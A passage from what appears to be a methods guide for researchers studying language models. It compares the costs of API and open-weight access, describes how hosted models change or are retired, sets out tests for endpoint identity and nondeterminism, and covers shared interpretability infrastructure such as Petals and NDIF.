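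### Tuning a small model instead

If the researcher needs labels for a dataset and isn't studying the hosted model itself, a small model may do the work more cheaply. Meher (2026), in *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?*, compared the two options for sorting terrorist attacks into nine types, such as bombings and kidnappings. The test set contained 37,709 descriptions. Meher ran three commercial APIs on a sample of 2,000 and projected the cost of labeling the whole set:

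| Model | Cost of one pass | Accuracy on the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $18.85 | 61.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $9.99 | 65.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | $3.77 | 56.5% |
| Small model tuned by Meher | $5–15 to train | 75.8% |

The three APIs together cost $32.61 per pass. The tuned model ran on an ordinary laptop and labeled the full test set in 5.5 minutes at no further charge.

One pass through the cheapest API costs less than the training, so tuning can save money only if the study needs repeated passes. Researchers revise their prompts and check the results before the final run, and Meher estimates that a real project costs 5 to 20 times as much as one pass, or $163 to $652 for the three APIs. These sums are still small for most funded projects, and differences in accuracy may matter more than differences in price.

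The comparison favors tuning in two ways. Meher had 170,623 labeled examples for training, and a researcher who had to pay people to label even a few thousand could spend far more than the API would cost. The API models also received no examples and no optimized prompt, and none was the strongest model available. A stronger model could be more accurate, but it would cost more. One pass with Opus 5.5 would cost about $450 if it used 500 reasoning tokens and 30 visible ones per description.

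### Falling prices and rented hardware

Prices keep falling, which is the usual reply to complaints about cost. In September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens. A year later, Anthropic released Opus 5.5 at $4 and $20. The rare-answer study would have cost about $401,000 at the older prices, compared with $107,000 now. Anthropic also cut the price of its Fable line by 20% between versions 5.1 and 5.2.

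These cuts make a fixed study cheaper, but the cost per task can still rise because researchers' tasks now can require far more tokens. In 2022 a typical test question needed one short answer, while a current agent may use millions of tokens on one task.

Another reply is that an API is cheaper than renting the hardware to run an open-weight model. This is true for small studies, because a rented machine costs money while the researcher installs and tests the software. Let $G$ be the rent per hour, $S$ the hours of setup, $q$ the number of requests the machine handles per hour, and $c$ the API's price per request. Both options cost the same when the number of requests is

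$$n^*=\frac{GS}{c-G/q}$$

Suppose a researcher rents four H100 cards for $10 per hour, spends 10 hours on setup, and runs a 70-billion-parameter model that generates 1,000 tokens per second across many parallel requests. With 500 output tokens per request, the machine handles 7,200 requests per hour, at about $0.0014 each. Compared with Opus 5.5, the break-even point is

$100 / ($0.0108 − $0.0014) ≈ 10,600 requests.

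That is slightly more than the rare-answer study needs for a single item. Opus 5.5 costs half as much in batch, which raises the break-even point to about 25,000 requests.

The rented machine never breaks even, however, against the February 2026 price of DeepSeek V3.2, a cheap hosted open-weight model. That model cost $0.26 per million input tokens and $0.38 per million output tokens through an API, or about $0.00024 per request here. The machine costs more per request even without the setup, and it would have to generate about 5,700 tokens per second to match the API price.

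| Option | 1,000 requests | 9.9 million requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $11 | $106,920 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in batch | $5 | $53,460 |
| Hosted DeepSeek V3.2 | $0.24 | $2,396 |
| Four rented H100 cards | $101 | $13,850 |

The calculation compares only prices. It leaves out differences in the models' ability and the researcher's own time, which may cost more than the machine. The throughput is assumed, and a short test should replace it with a measured figure. A rented machine can return token probabilities, so the rare-answer study would no longer need 9.9 million samples. It could score 1,000 prompts in one short session, for little more than the $100 of setup.

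### Higher bills at the same list price

A study can become more expensive even when the price per token stays the same, because a new model may split the same text into more tokens. Claude Haiku 5.5, for example, splits text into more tokens than Haiku 4.5, and Anthropic also changed the tokenizer with Opus 4.7. If a text takes 25% more tokens, its cost rises by 25%. Researchers who move a study to a newer model should recount the tokens in their prompts, which they can do with Anthropic's token-counting service before sending any requests.

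Extra reasoning adds more to the cost of a study than the same number of extra input tokens, because output costs five times as much as input on all three models in the price table. Opus 5.5 is 20% cheaper per token than Opus 5, but it reasons for longer, and Anthropic reports that the difference is greatest at the two highest effort settings. If the output grows by 25%, the lower output price saves nothing.

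Refusals can also add to the bill, because Anthropic charges for any response that a safety classifier stops partway through and for some early refusals. An early refusal of a 200-token prompt costs less than a tenth of a cent at Opus 5.5's input price. The lost data matters more, because repeating the refused questions may only produce more refusals. Refused requests also count against the account's rate limits.

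To track spending, the program should log the input, visible output and reasoning tokens for every request and stop when spending reaches a set limit. On Anthropic's platform, customers can also group costs by API key, so using separate keys makes each experiment's cost easy to see.

### Caching and research credits

Caching reduces the cost of sending the same text repeatedly. The provider stores the processed beginning of a prompt and charges less when a later request begins with the same text. On Opus 5.5, storing text for five minutes costs $5 per million tokens and reading it back costs $0.20, compared with $4 for ordinary input, so caching saves money from the first read. Storing text for an hour costs $8 per million tokens and saves money from the second read. Anthropic lets customers combine caching with the batch discount.

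Caching removes most of the waste that Liu and colleagues described. Sending their typical 41-example prompt 10,000 times to Opus 5.5 would cost about $165 in input, or about $12 with the examples cached. Caching also cuts the input cost of the 50-step agent from $10.20 to about $1.

But the saving depends on keeping the start of the prompt the same. If a researcher changes a sentence in the system prompt to test its effect, the provider must reprocess everything after that sentence at a higher price. Caching also doesn't help the rare-answer study, because its prompts have 200 tokens and Opus 5.5 caches only prompts of at least 512. Even free input would save only $8 of the $107 per item, because the rest is for output, which caching doesn't discount.

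Researchers can pay part of the bill with API credits. Some providers grant them to researchers who apply, and since October 2026 Anthropic's Max, Ultra and Team subscriptions have included monthly API credits. A $1,000 grant would cover the main runs and grading in the ordinary benchmark study if the researcher used batch processing, but it would cover only 9 of the 1,000 items in the rare-answer study, or 18 with batch processing.

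Credits don't add missing features to the API, so the researcher still needs 9,900 samples for each rare answer. Credits also give the provider some influence over which outside studies of its models go ahead. A group repeating a funded study may have to pay the full price, so papers should report the number of tokens and the list price as well as the amount the researchers paid.

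## Keeping results valid when the hosted model changes

A group that can afford to repeat a published study may still face the versioning and credit-assignment problems that Michaelov and colleagues describe. The model may have changed or disappeared, or the provider may have rewritten a system prompt or a filter without changing the model.

Users of a closed model can't check whether its name still refers to the same system. GPT-4o has had three dated versions, and OpenAI could change which of them the undated name referred to. Even if a version never changes, researchers can use it to replicate results only while the provider keeps it running.

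Components that a provider adds around a model can also mislead researchers about what the model itself can do. Michaelov and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which access to a calculator improved a system's arithmetic. If a provider added a calculator without announcing it, outsiders would wrongly attribute the improvement to the model.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes three incidents in 2025 in which Grok users on X received answers produced with a modified system prompt. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of them and a bad update for the third. A study of Grok on those days would have measured the effect of the modified prompt along with the model's own behavior.

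A provider could largely solve the versioning problem by offering exact versions, keeping them available for years and giving trustworthy assurances that they don't change. Michaelov and colleagues know of no provider that does all this. They also see no reliable way for users to solve the credit-assignment problem, so even with stable versions, researchers could evaluate and compare complete services but couldn't explain why one did better.

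### The prime-number test

The best-known evidence of changes between versions comes from Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* They gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same tasks. One task was to decide whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime, with and without an instruction to think step by step:

| Version | Accuracy with the instruction | Accuracy without it |
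|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March | 84.0% | 59.6% |
| GPT-4, June | 51.1% | 51.0% |
| GPT-3.5, March | 49.6% | 50.5% |
| GPT-3.5, June | 76.2% | 60.4% |

These figures come from a revised version of the paper. The first version used only 500 primes, and GPT-4's accuracy on them fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor objected that a model could get a perfect score on that test by always answering "prime". When they tried 500 composite numbers, the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". They argued that the test showed a change in behavior (what a model does with a particular prompt) but not a loss of capability (what it can do with a suitable prompt).

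The revision added 500 composite numbers, which only partly answers the objection. Chen and colleagues drew them at random from 1,000 to 20,000, where about 95% of composites have a factor below 30 and many are even. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded such easy cases. The June version of GPT-4 called about 99% of the numbers composite, which gives a score near 50% on a balanced test regardless of the model's ability.

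Other results in the paper suggest a change in behavior. GPT-4's average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4 because the June version did not follow the instruction to write out its steps. On a second task, counting "happy numbers" in an interval, accuracy with the instruction fell from 83.6% in March to 35.2% in June. Without the instruction, the reported differences imply accuracy of 27.0% in March and 32.0% in June. Most of the decline therefore came from the June version no longer following the instruction. The change is still a serious problem for a researcher whose method depends on that prompt.

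The study compared two dated versions that OpenAI offered at the same time. It shows how much a result can change when a provider points an undated model name to a new version, but it isn't evidence that a dated version changes without notice.

### Testing which model an endpoint serves

An endpoint is the address where a provider serves a particular model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test of whether two endpoints, or one endpoint on two dates, produce the same distribution of text. The researcher sends the same prompts to both and counts the positions at which pairs of answers have the same character. The test statistic is

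$$\bar{k}_{PP}+\bar{k}_{QQ}-2\,\bar{k}_{PQ}$$

where $\bar{k}_{PP}$ is the average number of matches between two answers from the first source, $\bar{k}_{QQ}$ is the same for the second source, and $\bar{k}_{PQ}$ is the average when one answer comes from each. Suppose answers from the same source match in 12 positions on average and answers from different sources in 10. The statistic is then 12 + 12 − 20 = 4. To see whether 4 could be chance, the researcher shuffles the answers between the two groups many times and counts how often the shuffled groups give a value at least as large.

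With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against distortions such as quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory. Gao and colleagues then compared 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models with the weights Meta had published and found that 11 differed. Each test cost at most $1. One Perplexity endpoint differed from Meta's weights as much as Llama 3 8B differs from GPT-3.5 Turbo. The paper discloses that co-author Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints passed every test.

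A failed test doesn't prove that a provider swapped the model. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that honest providers also choose different sampling settings, repetition penalties and default system prompts. Its test adjusts for these differences, then counts the answers that are still improbable under the claimed model. With 200 requests costing less than $0.16, the test usually detected an endpoint that sent 10% of its traffic to another model. But in one setting it never detected a switch to the previous release of the same model. The test also requires the claimed model's weights, so outsiders can't use it to check Claude or GPT-6.

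For a closed model, researchers can only compare an endpoint's current outputs with its earlier ones. Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and tracked the logprobs of the first output token. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. None were on the 19 OpenAI endpoints. This is some evidence that those endpoints are stable, but their combined observation time was only 6.9 years, so each could still change once every two or three years. The criteria for flagging a change were also strict enough to miss small ones.

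Thirty-four of the 37 suspected changes affected open-weight models. Michaelov and colleagues recommend hosted open-weight models partly because they consider the versions fixed, but only the published weights are fixed, and the host can change how it runs them. When Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about suspected changes, two didn't reply and two said they couldn't share details.

Tracking logprobs costs about $0.14 per endpoint per year at GPT-4.1's prices, but most of the newest flagship models don't return them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents an alternative that needs only text. It uses prompts for which the two most likely tokens have nearly equal probability, since even a small change to the model can alter which one ranks first. The method works at low temperature, a setting that the newest Claude and GPT models reject.

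Researchers should also buy access from the provider or an authorized cloud service. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) tested unofficial resellers and found one whose "GPT-5" and "GPT-4o-mini" gave statistically different answers from OpenAI's own.

### Different answers to identical requests

Even under greedy decoding, an unchanged model can answer the same request differently, because computers round numbers, which makes a sum depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, adding 1.00 + 0.004 + 0.004 from left to right gives 1.00, since each small number disappears in rounding. Adding the two small numbers first gives 1.00 + 0.008, which rounds to 1.01.

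On a hosted model, the order of additions can depend on other customers' requests, because the server processes many requests together in a batch and may use a different calculation routine when the batch size changes. Hydari and Iqbal credit this explanation to He and collaborators at Thinking Machines Lab (2025), who found that the routines usually give identical results for identical batches. A customer can't choose which batch a request joins. If two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then continues from that token.

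*BlockLock* (2026) reports that, across 1,316 test conditions on a single GPU, standard batching produced matching text in only 52.6% of comparisons. Three methods that controlled the batching raised this to 100%. Batching isn't the only cause of inconsistent output. In another test, Qwen3-8B's results varied even when it processed one request at a time, and the study traced this to a particular attention routine.

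A server can return exactly the same output each time a request is repeated, but this slows it down. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), routines from Thinking Machines produced identical output in 1,000 runs with about 61.5% overhead, which another team later reduced to about 34%. *LLM-42* (2026) found that one request requiring exact repetition could cut the throughput of its whole batch by 56%. Providers therefore have a commercial reason not to offer exact repetition.

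Rounding adds little to the sampling randomness in a study that averages many answers. It matters more when a researcher treats a single answer or logprob as exact. Chauvin and colleagues found that GPT-4.1's logprobs for the same one-letter prompt fluctuated over two weeks, so researchers should average several readings.

### Retired models and the papers about them

Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2026, one year after the date in its model ID, and requests to it now return an error. Researchers can apply for continued access. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was due to follow on 30 November, 14 months after the date in its ID.

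OpenAI scheduled a larger group for shutdown on 23 October 2026, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, the June 2023 version of GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, o1, o3-mini, o4-mini and GPT-4.1 nano, which had returned up to 20 logprobs per token. GPT-5 and o3 are due to shut down on 11 December. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three months for specialized variants, but previews may get only two weeks. Any of these periods can be shorter if safety or compliance requires it. A paper under review when the notice arrives may be published after the model it used has been shut down.

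The models tested in the prime-number study are no longer available. Both GPT-3.5 versions were already gone when the March version of GPT-4 shut down on 26 March 2026, and the June version was on the October shutdown list. Michaelov and colleagues write that research on a retired model "expires" with it, because nobody can replicate the research.

Researchers can still analyze a model's published responses after the hosted model changes. Chen and colleagues published their prompts and the responses, and Narayanan and Kapoor used those responses to show that GPT-4 often listed the possible divisors of a number without trying them. Anyone can still repeat that analysis or score the answers differently. But they can't ask the original model a new question, test another prompt on it or find out whether the original sample was unusual. If a paper kept only its average scores, nobody can do a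 new analysis of the responses either.

### Anthropic's text watermark

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic began to watermark the text of a new model, Claude Fable 5.1, including text sent through the API. A watermark is a statistical pattern in word choice that someone with the right key can detect. On 3 November Anthropic announced it for older models, including Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6. These models had therefore changed how they choose words while keeping the same names. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* now lists 19 watermarked models.

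*How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that Anthropic uses a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text method. A secret key and the few preceding words, instead of a random number, determine the choice between plausible next words such as "overcast" and "grey". The watermark has little or no effect where only one word is right, so code and factual passages contain less of it.

Anthropic says its internal tests found that watermarking had no effect on content, creativity or readability. It also cites Google DeepMind's tests, in which users rated watermarked and unwatermarked Gemini answers about equally and human raters saw no difference in quality. These tests are good evidence that readers won't notice the watermark, but they don't measure whether it affects a probability that a researcher estimates by sending the same prompt thousands of times.

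Repeated sampling assumes that each answer is an independent draw. If "overcast" and "grey" each have a probability of 0.5, a thousand independent answers would split about evenly between them. But if the key and the preceding words fully determined each choice, a thousand identical requests could all return "grey". Anthropic's explanation is simplified, and the actual method may prevent this, but the company doesn't document how it treats repeated requests. Even a partial effect would bias the estimate, and more samples wouldn't correct it.

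Researchers can roughly check whether the watermark affects their results on some older models, such as Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic warns that text from these models may not reliably carry the watermark if the user changes the temperature from its default. Setting the temperature to 0.99 barely alters the probabilities, so a clear difference between results at 0.99 and at the default would suggest that the watermark matters. For the same reason, an experiment comparing temperatures on these models may also be comparing watermarked with unwatermarked text. Independent researchers can apply to use Anthropic's watermark detector, which is in private preview.

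### A procedure for hosted studies

None of these precautions can keep a closed model available, but they make changes easier to notice and leave a usable record:

1. Use the most specific model ID on offer. OpenAI puts dates in IDs such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07". Anthropic's recent IDs, such as "claude-opus-5-5", have no date, so record the day of each request as well.
2. Log the full request, including the system prompt, tools, every setting, the API version and the version of the client library. Write down defaults too, since the provider can change them.
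3. Keep every raw response, with its token counts, stop reason and any refusal. Publish these files if privacy and the provider's terms allow it.
4. Run the experimental conditions in random order. If one prompt runs in the first week and another in the second, a change to the model between them will look like an effect of the prompt.
5. Repeat a fixed set of control questions at the start, middle and end of the study.
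6. Repeat the main result on an open-weight model, and save a copy of the weights.
7. Limit the claim to the service and the dates tested, unless other evidence supports a broader one.

The control set needs enough answers to detect a change that would matter. With 100 questions asked ten times each and an accuracy of about 80%, the 95% margin for the difference between two runs is at most ±3.5 percentage points. At the token counts used for the benchmark budget, each run costs about $25 on Opus 5.5. This control set can't rule out a two-point shift, so it offers little protection to a study whose main effect is that small. Frequent checks also produce false alarms. Ten independent comparisons at the usual 5% level have a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

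Questions the model sometimes gets wrong are the most useful controls, because its accuracy on them can rise or fall. Researchers should also track answer length, refusals and reasoning tokens. In the prime-number study, the drop in answer length from 638 characters to 4 would have revealed the change before anyone scored an answer. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) uses one fixed set of prompts for all models, so a laboratory can reuse the same controls across projects.

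Repeating a study on an open-weight model is often affordable. *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs* (Hilbig, 2026) compared five open-weight models running on a laptop with four commercial ones on 34 political science labeling tasks. On average, the best commercial model for each task beat the best open-weight one by only 0.015 on the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. The gap was about 0.05 on the most complex tasks. A result that also holds on an open-weight model doesn't depend on one company's service, though a result that fails to repeat may still be true of the closed model.

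Hilbig's paper also shows how much less a researcher can report about a hosted model than about an open-weight one. It gives most of the open-weight models a label that specifies the size and quantization, such as "gemma4:31b-it-q4_K_M", but for the commercial models it can give only a name, such as "gpt-5.5", and the month.

A methods statement for a study comparing two prompts might read as follows, with invented results:

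> We sent 10,000 requests to claude-opus-5-5 through Anthropic's API (version 2026-10-21) between 9 and 13 November 2026. We asked each of 500 questions ten times with each of two prompts, in random order. We set effort to "high", limited output to 16,000 tokens, and used no tools or system prompt of our own. Users can't control sampling on this model, and Anthropic watermarks its text. Safety classifiers stopped 41 requests, which we report separately. We ran 100 control questions ten times each on the first, third and fifth days, and accuracy stayed between 79.4% and 81.2%. The prompt that did better on Claude also did better on Gemma 4 31B (gemma4:31b-it-q4_K_M), which we ran on our own computer. Our archive contains every request and response. Our claims about Claude apply to Anthropic's service on these dates. We can't separate the model's contribution from that of hidden prompts, filters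 or reasoning.

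## Running open-weight models on shared or rented hardware

To repeat a result on an open-weight model, researchers need a machine that can run the model. *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* (Bau, 2024) argues that most academics can't meet the hardware and engineering demands of this kind of research on models above about 100 billion parameters. Researchers who don't own enough hardware can rent it, pay a company that hosts the model, or use a shared system such as Petals or the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a free American research service.

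| Route | What the researcher can reach | Cost | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own computer | Everything | Hardware and electricity | Memory |
| Rented GPUs | Everything | By the hour | Setup work and idle time |
| Commercial host | Text, sometimes logprobs | By the token, or by the hour for a dedicated copy | No activations |
| Petals | Vectors between layers, gradients, choice of each token | Free, if volunteers supply GPUs | Old models, inactive project |
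| NDIF | Activations, gradients, interventions | Free | Choice of models, US connection |

### Local and rented machines

A laptop is enough for some studies. Hilbig ran models with up to 31 billion parameters on a MacBook with 32 GB of memory. At 16 bits per parameter, the largest would have needed 62 GB, but Hilbig used a version compressed to roughly 4 bits. Compression can change a model's answers slightly, so the results apply to the compressed version.

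The largest open-weight models need far more memory. NVIDIA's *Models*, a catalog of hosted models, includes Kimi K3, with about 2.8 trillion parameters, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with 552 billion. At 2 bytes per parameter, Kimi K3's weights would take up 5.6 TB, enough to fill 70 H100 cards with 80 GB each. Even at 4 bits per parameter, they would need 18 cards.

*Where to Get Free H100 GPU Credits for AI Testing*, a blog post by GMI Cloud, which sells GPU time, lists mid-2026 rental prices of $2.69 to $6.74 per hour for one H100 at three competitors. Four H100s, enough for a 70-billion-parameter model, would cost about $11 to $27 per hour. At the top price, the break-even point with Opus 5.5 rises from the 10,600 requests calculated earlier to about 38,000.

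Researchers in the US can also apply for time on public supercomputers, such as the DeltaAI cluster run by the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) in Illinois. According to NCSA's *DeltaAI Allocations*, the entry level of the national ACCESS program requires only a project description, and graduate students can apply together with a faculty or staff member.

*OpenTela*, by Yao, Jiang and colleagues, explains that academic clusters mostly run batch jobs and often lack the software to keep an interactive model service running. A researcher can easily submit a fixed list of prompts as a batch job, but it is harder to try one intervention, look at the result and choose the next if each attempt has to wait in a queue and load the model again.

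### Commercial hosts of open-weight models

A commercial host runs the model for the researcher but returns little more than a closed model's provider does. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues point out that standard serving programs such as vLLM and TGI don't let users inspect or modify the model. Some hosts return logprobs, which are enough for many probability measurements but not for patching experiments.

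DeepInfra's *Current status* covers 172 models available to customers, including one the company was about to retire. Losing a hosted open-weight model is less serious than losing a closed one, because the researcher can run the same weights elsewhere.

Together AI's *dedicated models* describes deployments that customers rent by the hour at a price that depends on the hardware. Customers can also upload their own fine-tuned models, which is useful after training through a service such as Tinker.

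Some researchers can use hosted models for free. The National Research Platform, which the US National Science Foundation supports, offers open-weight models through an interface compatible with OpenAI's, according to UW–Madison's *National Research Platform (NRP)*. Code written for OpenAI's API may therefore need little more than a new address, key and model name. The platform is open to researchers and educators at institutions in the InCommon network and limits each person's use. They can also use its GPUs to run their own software and read activations.

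Hosts could offer interpretability tools without slowing their service much. *OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) added such tools to vLLM and tested ten of them, including steering, sparse autoencoders and jailbreak detection, on four models. The tools added up to 100 times less running time than existing frameworks did, and tools that were installed but switched off caused no measurable slowdown. The server could also turn a tool on for one customer's request without affecting other requests.

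Fast serving software calculates attention scores, the weights a model puts on earlier tokens, in small blocks and then discards them. Blum and colleagues therefore wrote a modified routine that keeps the scores above a chosen threshold. Their system is a prototype, but it weakens the argument that access to internal states must make a commercial service slow.

### How Petals splits a model

Borzunov and colleagues designed Petals for researchers who had some hardware but not enough for the whole model. Each volunteer's server holds a few consecutive layers. The researcher's computer, called the client, holds the embedding table, which turns tokens into vectors. For BLOOM-176B, this table has 3.6 billion parameters and accounts for most of the 12 GB of memory the client needs.

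To generate text, the client finds a chain of servers that together hold every layer. It looks up the vectors for the prompt, sends them through the chain and receives the final hidden states. It then calculates the next-token probabilities and chooses a token. Because the full distribution is available, the researcher can use any decoding rule, including beam search, which addresses much of the paper's complaint about control flow.

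Home computers used as servers can disconnect at any time, losing the attention keys and values they store for earlier tokens. The client keeps a copy of all the inputs it has sent to each server, so it can resend them to a replacement and continue.

Borzunov and colleagues also shortened the chain of servers by storing the model's weights in 8 bits instead of 16. This reduces the number of servers needed to hold BLOOM's 352 GB of weights from 44 to 22, if each has 8 GB of GPU memory. Average accuracy on three benchmarks hardly changed, going from 70.1% to 70.3% for BLOOM and from 75.3% to 74.9% for OPT-175B.

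Fine-tuning uses the same chain of servers in both directions. To adapt BLOOM to classify reviews, for example, a researcher can train a few prompt vectors and a small classifier, both stored on the client. The client sends a batch of reviews through the servers and calculates the loss. The servers then pass gradients back through their layers, and the client uses them to update the prompt vectors and classifier. The servers' weights never change, so several people can train different additions on the same servers at once. Updating all of BLOOM's weights with Adam, a common training algorithm, would take almost 3 TB of GPU memory.

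### Petals' speed and present state

Borzunov and colleagues compared Petals with offloading, the layer-by-layer loading described earlier. The offloading figures are best cases:

| Setup for BLOOM-176B | One text, steps per second | 64 texts in parallel, tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Petals, 3 local servers with an A100 each | 1.71 | 253.6 |
| Petals, 12 virtual servers, slow network | 0.57 | 44.3 |
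| Petals, 14 real servers in Europe and North America | 0.83 | 179.4 |
| Offloading, one A100 | 0.18 | 170.3 |
| Offloading, three A100s | 0.09 | 325.1 |

The 14 real servers used a mix of gaming and workstation GPUs and produced a token about every 1.2 seconds, more than four times as fast as offloading. Delays between servers slowed generation more than limited bandwidth did. On the three local servers, cutting bandwidth to a tenth reduced the speed only from 1.71 to 1.66 steps per second, but also adding a 100-millisecond delay reduced it to 1.23.

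For large batches, Petals had almost no advantage over offloading on one A100, and offloading on three A100s was faster. Petals was therefore useful for conversations and other text that the model has to generate token by token. A researcher scoring thousands of existing sentences could have done about as well with one good GPU and plenty of memory.

Later versions of Petals were faster. The project's *Run large language models at home, BitTorrent-style* reports up to 6 tokens per second for Llama 2 70B and up to 4 for Falcon 180B. But the latest packaged release still centers on those models and BLOOM, and in May 2026 SourcePulse's *petals by bigscience-workshop* showed that the code had last changed two years earlier. The public network may no longer serve the models a new project needs, so researchers would need to check before relying on it. Other people's machines also process the user's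 data, so the developers recommend a private network for sensitive material. A few laboratories could pool their GPUs to set one up, though they would have to maintain aging software.

### Sending an experiment to NDIF

NDIF keeps the whole model in one place, and researchers send their experiments to it. Northeastern University leads the project, which has a $9 million NSF award, according to NCSA's *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI*. Researchers write their experiments with NNsight, a free Python library that works with PyTorch, the standard software for neural networks.

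The patching experiment on France and Italy described earlier would look roughly like this, following the examples in NNsight's documentation:

```python
from nnsight import CONFIG, TransformersModel

CONFIG.set_default_api_key("YOUR_NDIF_KEY")
model = TransformersModel("meta-llama/Meta-Llama-3.1-70B")
paris = model.tokenizer.encode(" Paris", add_special_tokens=False)[0]
rome = model.tokenizer.encode(" Rome", add_special_tokens=False)[0]

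with model.trace("The capital of Italy is", remote=True):
    italy = model.model.layers[19].output[:, -2].save()

with model.trace("The capital of France is", remote=True):
    model.model.layers[19].output[:, -2] = italy
    last = model.output.logits[0, -1]
    m = (last[paris] - last[rome]).save()

print(m)
```

The indented lines run on NDIF's machines. The first block saves the vector at "Italy" after layer 20, which has index 19 because Python counts from zero. The index −2 selects the second-to-last token, the country's name. The second block patches that vector into the French run and calculates the difference between the two logits.

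The server returns only values marked with `save()`. The first block returns one vector of about 16 KB and the second returns a single number, while the layer outputs for one six-token prompt would take up about 8 MB. Without `remote=True`, NNsight runs the code on the researcher's own machine, so they can test a method on a small local model before running it on a large remote one.

In the design that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues published, NNsight turns the indented code into an intervention graph, a record of which operations depend on which values. Some connections carry values, such as the vector at "Italy", out of the model, and others put changed values back in. The graph can't contain a loop, so a change at layer 20 can't depend on what layer 60 produces later in the same run. NNsight sends the graph to NDIF, which combines it with the model's computation.

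Newer versions of NNsight instead extract the user's code and run it in a separate thread, which pauses until the model has computed the next value the code needs, according to a developer guide. Researchers therefore have to write their interventions in the order the model reaches them.

Many people can share one loaded model because each intervention affects only its own run. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues contrast this with Garçon, an internal Anthropic system that lets researchers attach arbitrary code to a model. Running arbitrary code makes sharing unsafe, so each user needs a separate copy of the model.

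### How fast NDIF is

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared NDIF with a cluster machine on which the researcher had to load the model first. They patched activations for a batch of 32 prompts, using OPT models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. Loading time on the cluster machine grew almost in proportion to model size. NDIF already had the models in memory but added a roughly constant communication delay, and it was faster for models with 3 billion parameters or more.

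A preloaded model saves the most time for researchers who would otherwise have to load models often. In a separate local test, NNsight took 6.0 seconds to load Llama 3.1 8B and 0.34 seconds to patch the batch, so preloading would save most of the total time for one quick test. A researcher who loads a model once and patches it all day would save very little time, but would still save the cost of the hardware.

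NDIF's developers compared private copies of NDIF and Petals. The two performed about equally when they only had to return the final hidden states, but NDIF was much faster at patching. With Petals, the client has to download the hidden states, change them and send them back, because the servers don't run the researcher's code. Although the developers were testing their own system, its advantage in patching follows directly from this difference in design.

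### NDIF's models and users

NDIF has one machine with eight H200 GPUs and six machines with four A40s each, according to its *Cracking open AI's black box*. In June 2026, NDIF kept Llama 3.1 8B and 70B loaded and had Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek R1 on standby. At 2 bytes per parameter, the 405B model needs 810 GB of the H200 machine's roughly 1,130 GB of GPU memory, which doesn't leave enough room for DeepSeek R1. This may be why both were on standby.

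In *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*, NDIF also lists OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20B and an image generator, and offers to load other models and training checkpoints on request. The Llama 3.1 models date from 2024, so anyone who wants to study a recent model should ask whether NDIF can load it before planning the experiment. A model the size of Kimi K3 wouldn't fit on the H200 machine even at 4 bits per parameter.

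NDIF is less clear about who may use the service. Its *Get Started* page describes the models as open for public use with a free key, but *The Fabric* restricts the NSF-funded machines to educational and research users with a US affiliation or collaborator. Researchers with neither should confirm that they are eligible before relying on the service. They can still use NNsight on their own hardware, and its developers released a new version in November 2026.

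### The European pilot

*eDIF* (Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a small European university could run a similar service. The team installed NDIF's software on eight RTX A6000 GPUs at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany. Sixteen researchers in seven countries, chosen from 29 applicants, used the system free of charge between 12 May and 25 June 2025.

The eight GPUs could serve only three models at once, because the software didn't allow different models to share a GPU. A DeepSeek model with 70.6 billion parameters took five GPUs, an 8-billion-parameter one took two, and GPT-2 small took the last. GPT-2 small's weights are only about 0.25 GB, so most of that GPU's 48 GB of memory was empty.

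The participants mainly used activation patching and the logit lens, a method that converts a middle layer's vectors into token predictions. They rated eDIF 4.2 out of 5 for ease of use, and by late June usage had reached over 700 requests on the busiest day. Most requests succeeded, but models sometimes froze, and some crashed when spread over several GPUs. Downloading activations was also slow, so users had good reason to do as much of the calculation as possible on the server.

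The pilot shows that a university can copy NDIF with modest hardware. Heithoff and colleagues found it harder to move the software to an existing supercomputing cluster in Erlangen, which has AMD GPUs. Replacing NVIDIA's software took only small changes. The larger problems were that the cluster didn't allow Docker, which NDIF uses to package its software, and limited how long a job could run.

### What is lost without the closed models

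None of these routes gives access to Claude, GPT-6 or Gemini. How much this limits a study depends on whether an open-weight model does the task well enough, and interpretability researchers have often used models much weaker than the best open ones. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues surveyed 184 interpretability papers more than two years ago. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6% studied only models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gives 25%, even though better open-weight models were already available. For many of these projects, moving to a larger open-weight model would have helped more than access to a closed one.

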